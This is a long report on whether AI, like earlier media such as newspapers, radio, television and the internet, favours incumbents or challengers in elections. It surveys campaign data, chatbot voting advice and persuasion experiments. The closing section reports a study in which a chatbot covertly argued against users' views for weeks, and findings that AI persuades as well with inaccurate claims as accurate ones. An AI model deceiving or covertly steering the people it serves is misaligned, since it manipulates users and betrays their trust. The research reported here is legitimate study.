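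Incumbents had about 20% less AI content than their challengers, with a margin of error from 15% to 25%. The absolute gap was small, at 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference by funding was even smaller. Campaigns at the 75th percentile of funding, with about $238,000, had only 0.002 (about 4%) more AI content than those at the 25th percentile, with about $20,000. The link between funding and AI content was no stronger for challengers than for incumbents, so a shortage of money is unlikely to be the main reason challengers used more AI.

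These findings count against the idea that small campaigns cannot afford AI. The researchers did not compare AI use with election results, so the findings do not show whether AI won anyone votes. Challengers may use AI to replace staff that incumbents already have, in which case more AI content would be a sign of weakness. The researchers also left out government websites, so anything incumbents produce through their office is missing from the data.

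The image results deserve particular caution because false alarms could account for most or all of the campaign images flagged as AI-made. The researchers tested the OpenAI model on 340 images that an earlier team had labelled, half of them as AI-made. It missed about a third of the AI-made images and wrongly flagged about one in ten of the others. It flagged only 6.1% of campaign images. Errors that affected incumbents and challengers equally would tend to hide a gap between them, but the two groups may post different kinds of pictures, so the detector's error rates may differ between them. The text detector has a better record, though it is less dependable on short posts.

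Even a perfect detector could detect AI only in what campaigns publish on the channels it covers, which here exclude video and phone calls. It would also miss the use of AI to decide which voters to contact, what to tell each of them, where to send volunteers and whom to ask for money. Of 129 candidates who had reported spending on AI tools, about half had no detected AI content. The most common purchases were Prompt.io and Calltime AI, and most vendors on the list sell help with outreach or logistics.

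A rich party's data would give it the greatest edge in such back-office work, but automating this work could also save a poor party the most labour. Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, told survey participants that automating routine tasks is "particularly beneficial for financially constrained campaigns". They wrote this description for an experiment on public attitudes, and it has yet to be tested on real campaigns.

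### Small and suppressed parties that use AI

Japan has the clearest case of a new party built around AI. Takahiro Anno, an AI engineer and science fiction writer, came fifth in the 2024 election for governor of Tokyo. During the campaign, his AI avatar answered more than 8,000 questions from voters, according to Schneier on Security. In 2025 he founded Team Mirai ("team future"), which uses AI to collect and sort citizens' policy suggestions, and won a seat in the upper house that July. The party took 11 seats in the lower-house election of February 2026, as 조 (2026), in *[허프 인터뷰] 일본 정당 팀미라이 대표 안노 타카히로* reported for HuffPost Korea.

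Anno argues that anyone can now obtain the ability to reason at low cost, according to News On Japan's *AI Will Change the Way Countries Are Run, Says Mirai Leader*. His party's headquarters still spent 186 million yen in 2025, according to 日本時事新聞's *チームみらい本部、初の収支報告で支出1億8619万円 ネット広告に4096万円* (2026). Of this, 45 million went on the deposits that candidates must pay to stand and 41 million on online advertising, mainly on large platforms such as X, Google and Meta. Better language models do not reduce these two expenses, which made up 46% of the total.

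Team Mirai made its gains in the same election that gave the Liberal Democratic Party, the country's largest, a historic victory (Ziegler, 2026, *Japans Opposition ist so tief gespalten wie noch nie*). This suggests that small parties can rise without large ones collapsing, although the weakness of the main opposition may have left room for newcomers. The Chudo Reform Alliance, an opposition party formed in January 2026, split back into its two original camps about seven months later (Ziegler, 2026, *Japans Oppositionspartei Chudo zerfällt nach nur sieben Monaten*).

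AI may also have contributed less to Team Mirai's success than the party's image suggests. Sanseito, a far-right party founded in 2020, won 15 seats in the same election with 7.44% of the vote, according to La Brèche's *Japon : le parti Sanseitō ou la menace d'une bascule populiste* (2026). It drew support from discontented people who had seldom voted before, and AI was not central to its appeal. Both parties benefited from proportional representation, which fills 176 lower-house seats and gives small parties a chance they rarely have in single-member districts. A bill described in Japan Today's *Japan parliament cuts to disproportionately hit female lawmakers* could abolish 45 of those seats, which would probably hurt small parties more than any difference in AI budgets.

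Pakistan Tehreek-e-Insaf (PTI), a large party in Pakistan, used AI to get around repression. It had governed until 2022, when parliament removed its leader, Imran Khan, as prime minister. Khan was in prison during the campaign for the February 2024 election, and the authorities prevented the party from holding normal rallies. In December 2023 PTI held a rally online and played a speech based on notes Khan had passed to his lawyers, in a clone of his voice. The Supreme Court then upheld a decision to take away the party's cricket-bat symbol, which many voters who could not read relied on to find the party on the ballot. Its candidates had to stand as independents, each with a different symbol.

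They still won more seats than any party, about 93 of the 265 contested, and PTI used an AI version of Khan's voice to claim victory. PTI already had millions of supporters and a famous leader, so the cloned voice probably helped keep that following together but did little to create it. AI gave the party a way to reach voters, but its two main rivals formed a government without PTI, and Khan stayed in prison.

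A party can also fail at the first step, getting on the ballot. In 2022 a Danish artists' collective founded the Synthetic Party, with a programme written by AI, but it did not collect enough signatures to run in that year's general election.

### Asking a chatbot how to vote

Voters can also use AI themselves, by asking a chatbot which party to choose. This might help small parties, because a chatbot can explain the programme of a party that cannot afford to advertise. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) describes an experiment with about 3,000 people in which using AI to look into political questions improved their knowledge about as much as an ordinary internet search did.

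Chatbots do less well when voters ask them to recommend a party. In October 2025, a week before a general election, the Dutch data protection authority published a test of four chatbots. It used the country's established voting-advice websites to build profiles of imaginary voters from the parties' positions, then asked each chatbot which party suited each voter best. The chatbots chose either Geert Wilders's Party for Freedom or the alliance of GreenLeft and Labour, the two largest groups in the outgoing parliament, in 56% of cases. One chatbot chose them in over 80% of cases. The Christian Democrats almost never came first, even when a profile matched their views.

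The authority compared the pattern to a vacuum cleaner that sucks voters on the right towards one party and voters on the left towards another. One possible cause is that the models' training text mentions these two parties far more often than their rivals. If so, chatbots would give more visibility to parties that are already prominent, much as Vacarelu feared, without those parties paying for it. The bias would also lag behind changes in popularity, since newly popular parties appear less in older text.

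The effect on the election was probably small. The two favoured parties together won about 30% of the vote. If one voter in ten asked a chatbot that chose these parties 56% of the time, and one in ten of those voters followed its advice, the parties would have gained about a quarter of a percentage point (0.1 × 0.1 × 26), or less than half a seat in a parliament of 150. If half the electorate asked and a quarter of those followed the advice, the gain would be more than three points, or about five seats.

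Both parties the chatbots had favoured lost seats in the election. Wilders's party fell from 37 seats to 26, and the left alliance from 25 to 20. The liberal party D66 rose from 9 seats to 26, and the Christian Democrats, whom the chatbots had ignored, rose from 5 to 18.

### Leaders and newcomers inside parties

A party can also ossify if the same people keep control of it whatever its members want. In *Political Parties* (1911), the sociologist Robert Michels asked why even organisations devoted to equality come to be run by a few leaders, using the German Social Democratic Party as his main example. Hundreds of thousands of members cannot run a campaign or negotiate a law together, so they leave the work to delegates and paid officials. The officials acquire skills that ordinary members lack, and they control the party's money, its newspapers and the agenda of its congresses. Members come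 to depend on their leaders and stop challenging them, while the leaders grow attached to their positions. Michels called this tendency the iron law of oligarchy.

The law has exceptions, such as the American printers' union that Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied in *Union Democracy* (1956), where two organised factions regularly voted each other out of office. They attributed this partly to the members, who were well educated, had many political skills and met in clubs that the leaders did not control. AI could spread such skills more widely. A member with a good language model can analyse the party's accounts or draft an alternative programme, tasks that once required help from headquarters.

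In 1995, Richard Katz and Peter Mair argued that established parties had come to depend less on members and more on the state, and that they behaved like a cartel of firms. The parties vote themselves public subsidies and share them out largely according to past results, which makes losing less damaging and makes it harder for outsiders to enter. In the contest formula, such subsidies keep the ratio x/y high however cheap AI becomes. Still, green and radical-right parties won seats in many European parliaments, and Katz and Mair expected outsiders to gain support by attacking the established parties as a closed club.

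AI could strengthen party leaders through their control of voter data. In December 2015 the Democratic National Committee, which runs the Democratic Party in the United States, briefly cut off Bernie Sanders's presidential campaign from the party's voter database after his staff had looked at records belonging to Hillary Clinton's campaign. The Sanders campaign sued and regained access within about a day, but the dispute showed how much a rebel candidate can depend on data that party officials control. AI that predicts which voters can be won over makes such a database more useful, so losing access to it would do a campaign more harm.

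Automation could also make party leaders less dependent on their activists. Leaders have traditionally needed local volunteers to knock on doors and junior staff to write speeches, and both can refuse to work for someone they dislike. If AI does more of this work, their refusal matters less. Headquarters could use AI to write material for every candidate and check each public statement against the party line. The argument on Schneier on Security that automation strengthens whoever runs a government also applies to party headquarters.

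The same tools let a newcomer do without a research department or a press office. Whether that is enough to win a nomination depends on how the party selects its candidates. A rebel can appeal directly to voters if they choose the nominee in a primary. But if party leaders draw up the candidate list, a rebel still needs their approval, and they could use AI to search applicants' old posts for signs of disloyalty.

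There is little evidence yet about which of these effects is stronger. Gueorguieva and colleagues mostly studied candidates who had already won their party's nomination, so their data cannot show whether AI helps outsiders get that far. Individual cases do not settle the question either. In September 2025 the Path to Rebirth, a small Japanese party without a seat in parliament, announced that an AI would lead it and decide matters such as how to divide resources among members, with a doctoral student as its assistant. The founder had resigned after the party's election defeats, so the party had little hierarchy left for AI to preserve. In Pennsylvania, Shamaine Daniels used an AI system to telephone voters while seeking the Democratic nomination for a seat in Congress in 2024. She lost the primary to Janelle Stelson, a former television news presenter long familiar to many voters.

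## What earlier technologies did to electoral competition

Newspapers, radio, television, computers and the internet each changed how politicians win votes, and researchers have had far longer to study them than AI. The best studies compare places that had access to a medium with similar places that did not, because much else changed between the elections before a technology arrived and those after. Their results suggest that a medium tends to help challengers when it is open to newcomers and incumbents when the government controls it. Both patterns have exceptions, some of which resemble AI.

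### Newspapers

American newspapers opened and closed often in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when most voters had few other sources of political news. In *The Effect of Newspaper Entry and Exit on Electoral Politics*, Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson (2009) compared counties where a daily newspaper opened or closed with other counties in the same state and year. In their main results, which cover 1869 to 1928, one more daily raised turnout by about 0.3 percentage points, and a county's first daily raised it by 1.0. Trade and legal newspapers, which carried little politics, had no such effect, so local economic growth probably does not explain the result.

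The three economists found no clear effect on incumbents. They estimated that a newspaper reduced the incumbency advantage in House elections by 1.7 percentage points, but a difference of that size could be due to chance. Partisan newspapers also won few votes for their party. When a Republican newspaper arrived, the Republican share of the presidential vote barely changed, and the economists could rule out a gain of more than half a percentage point. Readers may have discounted what they read in openly partisan newspapers.

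More information helps incumbents who have governed well. Drago, Nannicini and Sobbrio found in *Meet the Press* (2014) that the arrival of a local newspaper in Italian cities between 1993 and 2010 raised the sitting mayor's chance of re-election. City governments also became more efficient. Mayors may have worked harder because reporters were watching, and voters may have rewarded them for it.

American politicians had good reason to try to control the press. State governments gave printing contracts to loyal papers and jobs to their editors, and half of all dailies still declared a party affiliation in the 1920s. In *Do Newspapers Serve the State?* (2014), Gentzkow, Petek and colleagues tested whether this patronage worked. They tracked Democratic papers' share of newspaper circulation as control of state governments changed hands between 1869 and 1928, and also compared circulation after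 close elections. Neither method showed that the party in power gained readers for its papers. Depending on the method of calculation, the data rule out a gain in share of more than about two percentage points.

The exception was the South after the Civil War, where Republican state governments supported papers that few local readers or advertisers would pay for. When Democrats took over, the Democratic share of daily circulation rose by about ten percentage points. Elsewhere, papers could support themselves through advertising and sales, and 470 American cities still had at least two competing dailies in 1928. The study provides less evidence about places where one party never lost power, because its method depends on changes of government. Its measures of what papers printed are also rough.

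Timothy Besley and Andrea Prat, in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (2006), explained why competition makes a press harder to control. Suppose that n news outlets know of a scandal and the government offers to pay each of them to keep quiet. If all the others stay silent, the one that publishes will attract the whole audience, which is worth a. No outlet will therefore accept less than a, and buying silence is worthwhile only if

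n × a < V,

where V is what suppressing the story is worth to the government. If the whole audience is worth €5 million, silencing two outlets costs €10 million and silencing twenty costs €100 million, even though each of the twenty would normally earn only a small part of that €5 million.

Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran Peru's secret police in the 1990s, paid bribes that fit this reasoning. John McMillan and Pablo Zoido studied his records in *How to Subvert Democracy* (2004) and found that he typically paid the owner of a television channel about a hundred times as much as a politician. In September 2000, Canal N, a small cable channel whose owner he had not bribed, broadcast a video of him bribing a congressman, and President Alberto Fujimori's government fell within months.

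### Radio

German radio before the Second World War is the clearest case of a single medium helping whoever controlled it. Stations carried almost no politics until 1929, when the government of the Weimar Republic, Germany's first democracy, introduced political news slanted in its own favour. It gave airtime to other parties but refused it to the Nazis and the Communists. After Adolf Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, his government took over the stations and filled them with Nazi propaganda.

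Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, used these two changes to measure radio's effect on votes. They calculated the signal strength in each locality from the transmitters' location and power and the terrain. They then compared how the Nazi vote changed in places with good and poor reception across the five parliamentary elections from 1928 to March 1933.

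| Election | Nazi share of the vote | Estimated share without radio |
|---|---|---|
| September 1930, under pro-Weimar radio | 18.2% | 22.3% |
| March 1933, after five weeks of Nazi radio | 43.9% | 41.0% |

Radio accounted for about a quarter of the votes the Nazis gained between November 1932 and March 1933. This effect was modest, but it may have given the Nazis and their nationalist coalition partner their majority. Together they won just under 52% of the vote, including the partner's 8%. Without radio they would have won about 49%, assuming it had no effect on the partner's vote. They also had other means of winning. By election day the government had suspended most civil liberties and arrested Communist leaders, and Nazis had attacked Social Democratic meetings.

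The effect of propaganda also depended on what listeners already believed. Once the Nazi dictatorship was secure, radio propaganda increased denunciations of Jews in places with a long history of antisemitism. It reduced denunciations in places without that history, which suggests that people who distrusted the message turned further against it.

Before 1933, government control of radio slowed the rise of the Nazis, who went on to abolish elections. So control by an incumbent can protect a democracy for a time. But the same control later let Hitler put his party on every station in the country without creating a new institution. This is a precedent for Peterson's worry that a bad government could inherit automated procedures from a good one.

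### Television

The incumbency advantage in US House elections rose from 2 or 3 percentage points of the vote in the early 1950s to about 8 in the late 1960s. The number of districts with a television station more than doubled over roughly the same period. Prior (2006) argued in *The Incumbent in the Living Room* that local television caused part of the rise in the incumbency advantage.

Television stations needed programmes on public affairs to satisfy the federal regulator but had little money to make them. Congress had its own studios, where members could record a five-minute film for about $12, compared with several hundred dollars elsewhere. About 300 of the 435 House members used the studios regularly in 1964. Stations in their districts broadcast the films free, sometimes as part of the evening news. Challengers had no such studio and seldom appeared on the news.

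Prior tested the argument with surveys and election results. Among voters with little education, the estimated chance of voting for the incumbent rose from 56% in districts without a television station to 64% in districts with three. These voters also knew more about their representative where there were more stations, but no more about the challenger. Television had almost no effect on voters with an average education, who were already more likely to read about politics. In the election results, television's estimated contribution to the incumbency advantage grew from half a point or less in most of the 1950s to 2.8 points in 1968. It made up about a third of that advantage in the late 1960s.

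Prior acknowledged a weakness in the study. The ideal test would follow each district before and after it got its first station, but boundary changes and uncontested races left too few usable cases. So Prior mostly compared districts with more stations to districts with fewer, controlling for differences such as size and the quality of the challenger.

Ansolabehere, Snowberg and Snyder (2006), in *Television and the Incumbency Advantage in U.S. Elections*, used a different comparison and found no effect. Some Americans get their television from a neighbouring state, whose stations have little reason to cover those viewers' politicians. If television helps incumbents, they should do worse among these viewers. In Senate and governor races from the 1950s to the 1990s, the difference was small and inconsistent in direction, and could easily have been due to chance.

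Prior objected that nobody could check how much less coverage the out-of-state stations gave incumbents in the 1960s. A second objection is that advertising on those stations reaches many people who cannot vote in the race, so it may favour incumbents, who have more money to waste. Later evidence partly answers the first objection. Moskowitz (2021), in *Local News, Information, and the Nationalization*, found that viewers of in-state stations have access to far more coverage of their governor and senators and know more about them.

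Both results could be right, since they concern different offices. Senate challengers are often well-known politicians whom reporters would cover anyway, whereas a House challenger in the 1960s might never appear on screen. The advantage in House races may also have been temporary. Stations later replaced political news with crime and celebrities, and cable channels drew viewers away. *House members on the news* examined two years of more recent transcripts and found that local stations give members little coverage outside the campaign season, and that incumbents in competitive races get only slightly more than their challengers.

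Television did much more damage to an incumbent party in Russia. In the 1999 parliamentary election, NTV was the only national channel independent of the government, and about a quarter of the population could not receive it. Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya compared areas with and without its signal in *Media and Political Persuasion* (2011). Access to NTV cut the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points, a large effect for a party that won 23% nationally, and raised the combined vote of the main opposition parties by 6.3 points. In 2001 the state-controlled gas company Gazprom took over the channel.

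### Voter databases and district boundaries

Computers first affected elections by helping politicians decide whom to contact and where to draw district boundaries. American parties now hold a file on almost every registered voter. Eitan Hersh argued in *Hacking the Electorate* (2015) that campaigns learn much more from public records, such as party registration and whether a person voted in past elections, than from commercial data about shopping habits. Legislators decide which public records campaigns may see, so incumbents have some control over what their challengers can learn about voters.

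A simple calculation shows what such a file is worth. Suppose a campaign contacts N people to remind them to vote, each contact raises the chance of voting by e, and a fraction q of the people contacted are its own supporters. Its net gain in votes is

N × e × (2q − 1).

In an evenly divided district, a campaign that contacts 10,000 people at random gains nothing, because it mobilizes as many opponents as supporters. If each contact raises turnout by two percentage points, a voter file that correctly identifies supporters 80% of the time gains the campaign a net 120 votes. Improving the file's accuracy to 90% adds only 40 more. A challenger therefore gains more from getting a basic file than from upgrading to the best one, and laws that open voter records to every candidate narrow the gap between campaigns.

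Both outsiders and incumbents have used new campaign technology, but incumbents have more time to build their systems. Barack Obama's 2008 campaign used data and online fundraising to defeat Hillary Clinton, whom much of the Democratic establishment supported, for the party's nomination. By 2012 Obama was the incumbent, and his staff had spent years refining their tools. Mitt Romney's campaign built its turnout system, Orca, in a few months, and it failed on election day. Neither of Obama's victories proves much about the effect of these tools, since the candidates differed in many other ways.

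Redistricting, the redrawing of electoral boundaries, gives incumbents a more direct use for computers. In most American states the legislature draws the boundaries, so the winners of one election can shape the next. Imagine a state with ten equal districts and two parties that each have half the vote. The party in power packs its opponents into three districts, where they have 80% support. That leaves them with about 37% in each of the other seven:

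(10 × 50 − 3 × 80) / 7 ≈ 37.

A party in power with half the vote can win seven of ten seats by packing its opponents' voters into three districts, and it keeps all seven unless its opponents gain 13 points everywhere. If it packs those voters into two districts instead, it wins eight seats with 57.5% of the vote in each, but it would lose all eight if its opponents gained just over 7.5 points everywhere. Mapmakers can use software to test many possible boundaries against past results and choose how much safety to give up for extra seats.

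Wisconsin's Republicans drew such a map in 2011. The next year they won 60 of the 99 seats in the state assembly with 48.6% of the statewide vote, and they kept their majority throughout the following decade. In 2022 a new Republican-drawn map changed the old one only slightly, and the state's supreme court struck the new map down in 2023. A Democrat won the governorship, which depends on the statewide vote, in 2018. District boundaries can protect a party's majority in a legislature without making a president or governor any harder to vote out.

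Parties sometimes agree to protect each other's seats. In 2001 California's legislature adopted district boundaries that made most seats safe for whichever party held them. In 2004, 153 of the state's seats in Congress and the state legislature were up for election, and none changed party. Voters later gave the job of drawing districts to an independent commission.

Redistricting does not always help individual incumbents, however, because new boundaries can separate them from voters who know them. John Friedman and Richard Holden (2009), in *The Rising Incumbent Reelection Rate*, found that changes in redistricting had reduced House members' chances of re-election over time, and suggested that tighter legal limits on mapmakers were the reason. Some of those limits have since weakened. In 2019 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal courts could not strike down a map for favouring a party.

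States usually redraw their congressional districts once a decade, after the census. Texas Republicans did so again in August 2025, at President Donald Trump's urging, to gain up to five seats. That November, Californians voted to replace their commission's map with one meant to give Democrats up to five more. Such gerrymanders can cancel out nationally and still reduce competition. In *Widespread partisan gerrymandering mostly cancels nationally, but reduces electoral competition*, Christopher Kenny and colleagues (2023) compared the maps drawn after the 2020 census with large numbers of computer-drawn maps that had no partisan aims. The real maps gave Republicans only about two extra seats on average, but they made the House less responsive to changes in the national vote.

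Opponents can use the same method to expose a rigged map. The political scientist Jowei Chen had a computer draw 1,000 congressional maps of Pennsylvania that followed ordinary districting rules. None gave Republicans as many as the 13 of 18 seats they held under the existing map. The evidence mattered because the state's supreme court was willing to act on it, and the court threw out the existing map in 2018.

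### The internet and social media

The internet let people publish without a printing press or a broadcasting licence. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021) combined surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries from 2008 to 2017 with maps of third-generation (3G) mobile coverage. On average, approval of the government fell as coverage spread. It fell only where the authorities did not censor the internet, and it fell further where they censored newspapers and television. After the Panama Papers leak revealed hidden offshore wealth in 2016, people in regions with 3G became more likely to see their governments as corrupt. In the few countries with the least corruption, the spread of 3G raised approval.

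Incumbent parties also lost votes as 3G spread, according to FREE Policy Briefs' *Political Implications of the Rise of Mobile Broadband Internet* (2021), which summarises results from 102 parliamentary elections in 33 European democracies between 2007 and 2018. Those votes went to populist parties that campaigned against the whole establishment, while other opposition parties gained nothing. Established parties could therefore lose their dominant positions, which is the opposite of the frozen hierarchy Vacarelu expects. But some of the populist parties that replace them might be less willing to give up power later.

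Social media also made it easier for unknown candidates to raise money. In *Social Media and Political Contributions*, Maria Petrova, Ananya Sen and Pinar Yildirim (2021) compared donations to candidates for Congress just before and just after the candidates joined Twitter (now X), and checked whether donations rose more in regions where many people used it. Over a campaign, joining raised donations to candidates who had never served in Congress by 1% to 3.1%, mostly from people who had not given to them before. The effect on experienced politicians was negligible. A gain of 3% is small compared with the fundraising lead that incumbents had at the time.

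An open internet can weaken a dominant party, as it did in Malaysia. The Barisan Nasional coalition had governed since independence in 1957 and had strong influence over newspapers and television. In the 1990s the government promised not to censor the internet because it wanted to attract technology companies. In *The Unintended Consequences of Internet Diffusion*, Luke Miner (2015) estimated how many people were online in each district by matching internet addresses to places. Districts with more internet users also differ in wealth and education, so he relied on the variation in internet use that came from distance to the country's main data cables. He estimated that internet access accounted for 6.6 percentage points of the swing against the coalition in the 2008 election, nearly half of the total.

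The coalition lost its two-thirds majority that year but stayed in office. In 2013 it won 133 of the 222 seats in parliament with 47% of the vote, against 51% for the opposition, because its rural strongholds had far fewer voters per seat than the cities. It lost power only in 2018, after a huge corruption scandal had split its leadership. An open medium had reduced the coalition's support ten years earlier, but the electoral boundaries delayed its defeat.

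### How well the pattern holds

These cases can serve as a rough test of the claim that open media help challengers and controlled media help incumbents.

| Case | Who controlled access | Effect on incumbents |
|---|---|---|
| US newspapers, 1869–1928 | Competing private owners | No clear effect |
| German radio, 1930 | The government | Helped, by holding back the Nazis |
| German radio, March 1933 | The new Nazi-led government | Helped |
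| US local television, 1960s | Private stations | Helped in the House, no clear effect elsewhere |
| Russian television, 1999 | The independent channel's owner | Hurt |
| Italian local papers, 1993–2010 | Private owners | Helped mayors |
| Internet in Malaysia, 2008 | Almost no restrictions | Hurt |
| Mobile internet in Europe, 2007–2018 | Almost no restrictions | Hurt |

Government control of the media looks like the more dependable half of the pattern, but that may be partly because researchers have fewer cases of it. When a government controls every outlet, there is often no region without coverage to use as a comparison. Control can also fail, as it did in Poland, where the Law and Justice party used public television to campaign and still lost its majority in 2023. German propaganda backfired among listeners who rejected its message, and voters who see prices rising may react the same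 way to a broadcaster that tells them all is well.

Open access helps challengers less reliably. Private companies owned American television and both sides were allowed to use it, but this meant little because House members could supply it with free material and challengers could not. In Italy, incumbents seem to have gained partly by governing better. This kind of advantage does not threaten democracy, since voters can withdraw it when performance declines.

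*Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) found that VK, Russia's largest social network, increased both protest against the government and support for it. The paper studied VK when it was still fairly free of state control. It used the hometowns of students who had been at university with VK's founder to explain why the network spread early in some cities. A city with 10% more users had 19% more people at the anti-government protests of 2011. VK seems to have helped opponents of the government find one another without turning other users against it.

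An open medium's effect also depends on what people could learn before it arrived. NTV and the Malaysian internet gave voters criticism that was largely missing from other national media, and 3G hurt governments most where they censored the traditional press. Adding one more newspaper in a country full of competing newspapers had no clear effect. This suggests that AI tools open to everyone would help challengers most in countries where the government dominates the media but does not restrict AI, though most such governments would probably restrict it before long.

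The fall in the American incumbency advantage after mobile internet spread is harder to explain in this way, because the US press was already free. Perhaps local media had covered challengers too little for voters to know them, as Prior found for the 1960s. If so, a free press does not by itself make voters equally familiar with both candidates.

### Whether data now favours central control

In a 2025 essay for Project Syndicate, the political scientist Ian Bremmer argues that technology no longer favours outsiders. Two decades ago he described the relation between a country's openness and its stability as a J-shaped curve, in which closed dictatorships are fairly stable, half-open countries are the most likely to collapse, and mature democracies are the most stable. He says the early internet shifted the curve in favour of open countries by spreading information and connecting citizens.

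Bremmer thinks a second wave of technology reversed this. Large platforms become more useful as more people join them, so data accumulates with a few companies and governments, which can use it to watch people and steer what they see. AI would strengthen whoever holds the most data and the best models. He expects both very closed and very open societies to become more fragile at first. Later, as control over the most advanced models consolidates, closed systems would become the stable ones. He makes an exception for a world where freely available models prevail, and mentions engineers and activists in Taiwan who are building one on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

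The election studies only partly support this account. Guriev and colleagues found that governing parties in Europe lost votes as mobile internet spread, using data from 2007 to 2018, when smartphones and large platforms were already collecting data on a vast scale. The advantage of holding national office has also generally fallen. But it has grown in autocracies, and 3G did not reduce approval of governments that censored the internet. Bremmer may therefore be right that data technology helps closed regimes, but wrong that it has made elected governments harder to defeat.

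His examples of backsliding also have causes other than data. As he notes, the governments of Hungary and Turkey weakened the press and the courts, but mainly through new laws, political appointments and friendly media owners. Montesinos had done something similar in Peru by paying bribes and filming them. Better surveillance might make such a government more secure, but it does not explain why voters, judges and legislators failed to stop that government earlier.

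Bremmer also treats control by companies and control by governments as parts of the same trend, although they can affect elections differently. A platform that knows a great deal about voters can sell advertising to both candidates, so its power helps the incumbent only if its owners take the incumbent's side or the government can make them do so. Besley and Prat's reasoning partly supports Bremmer, because three companies are easier to pressure than three hundred newspapers. A government that grants contracts and regulates AI could also apply pressure without spending money.

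His exception for open models matters more than he acknowledges. The best freely downloadable models are not far behind the most advanced ones. A government can forbid people to use a downloaded model, but it cannot make the developer change or withdraw every copy. Open models therefore give the opposition a tool that is hard to take away. But the government can use them too, and they don't give the opposition access to its tax records or police files.

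### How AI compares with its predecessors

Like American newspapers in 1900, most AI services belong to private companies that compete for paying customers and need little money from political parties. Commercial income helped keep the newspapers independent. But hundreds of cities had rival daily papers, while only a few companies build the most advanced AI models. Those companies need huge data centres, electricity and permits, so governments can offer or threaten to withhold more than the printing contracts they once gave newspapers.

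A chatbot resembles radio in that a change made in one place can reach millions of people at once. Its owner can change how it answers political questions as quickly as Hitler's government changed the news. Germans in 1933 could rarely choose a station with a different view, while users today can ask a second chatbot or search for themselves. However, opponents could listen to a radio broadcast and publish a reply. They can't do this with a chatbot, because it answers each person privately and may word its answer differently each time. Outsiders can look for bias only by asking it many questions, as the Dutch data protection authority did in 2025.

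Television helped House incumbents because Congress paid for studios that challengers could not use. A parliament that bought AI systems for its members to write newsletters, answer letters and prepare videos would create a similar imbalance, even if every candidate could buy the same software. AI could also undo part of television's effect, which in the 1960s was greatest on people who found newspapers hard to follow. A chatbot can explain a challenger's record to these people as simply as an incumbent's, but they would first have to know that the challenger exists and care enough to ask.

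The older uses of computers in politics tend to add to the power of those who already have it, and AI is likely to do the same in those areas. A better model extracts more information from a voter file, but only for a campaign that has one. AI can also draw district boundaries, though mapmakers could already produce and test thousands of maps without it. They still needed a legislature willing to adopt the map and courts that would let it stand, and AI does not give a challenger either of these.

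AI's closest predecessor is the internet, which also made it cheap to start a campaign and speak to strangers. But candidates still had to write their own speeches, answer their own messages and recruit people to do the rest. AI can do much of that work, which may help a newcomer without staff more than a free website did. AI can also reduce the labor a government needs to read what everyone else writes. This task once required so many people that it limited how closely the authorities could watch their opponents.

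## Whether AI persuasion favours those already in office

Persuasion is the most direct way AI could help incumbents win elections. It would help them only if AI can change enough votes to affect the result and incumbents can use it better than their rivals. Experiments have measured how much AI can change opinions. The evidence on who benefits comes mainly from individual countries. The most useful case is Hungary, where a government with nearly every advantage of office used AI heavily in 2026 and lost.

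### How well AI persuades people who agree to talk

In 2025 two large studies showed that a conversation with a chatbot can change political views. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Hause Lin and colleagues in *Nature*, had chatbots argue for leading candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved Donald Trump's likely voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, a candidate's opponents shifted by about 10 points. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, published in *Science*, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Chatbots persuaded best when they filled their replies with facts and evidence, while tailoring the arguments to each person added little.

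*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. In the first three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged typed messages, usually for about 14 minutes, with a person or an AI model that argued for the proposal, and rated their agreement again. A control group instead chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics.

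| Persuader | Gain in agreement over the control group, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. After the AI had beaten them, 43 of them practised against it and saw what it would have written in their place, but they still did not match it. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

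AI's advantage seems to come from the speed and length of its replies. They averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted well how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

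In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence over the control group, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. So AI can affect what people do as well as what they say, at least when the cost is small and they can act at once.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. Among participants who answered again five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

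### Why a campaign would achieve less

People in these experiments had agreed to take part, and the researchers paid them to stay and read. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had used the service for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned them to three groups for another eight weeks.

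For one group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against the user's view.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader index of three questions, the covert argument had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation had an effect of 0.36.

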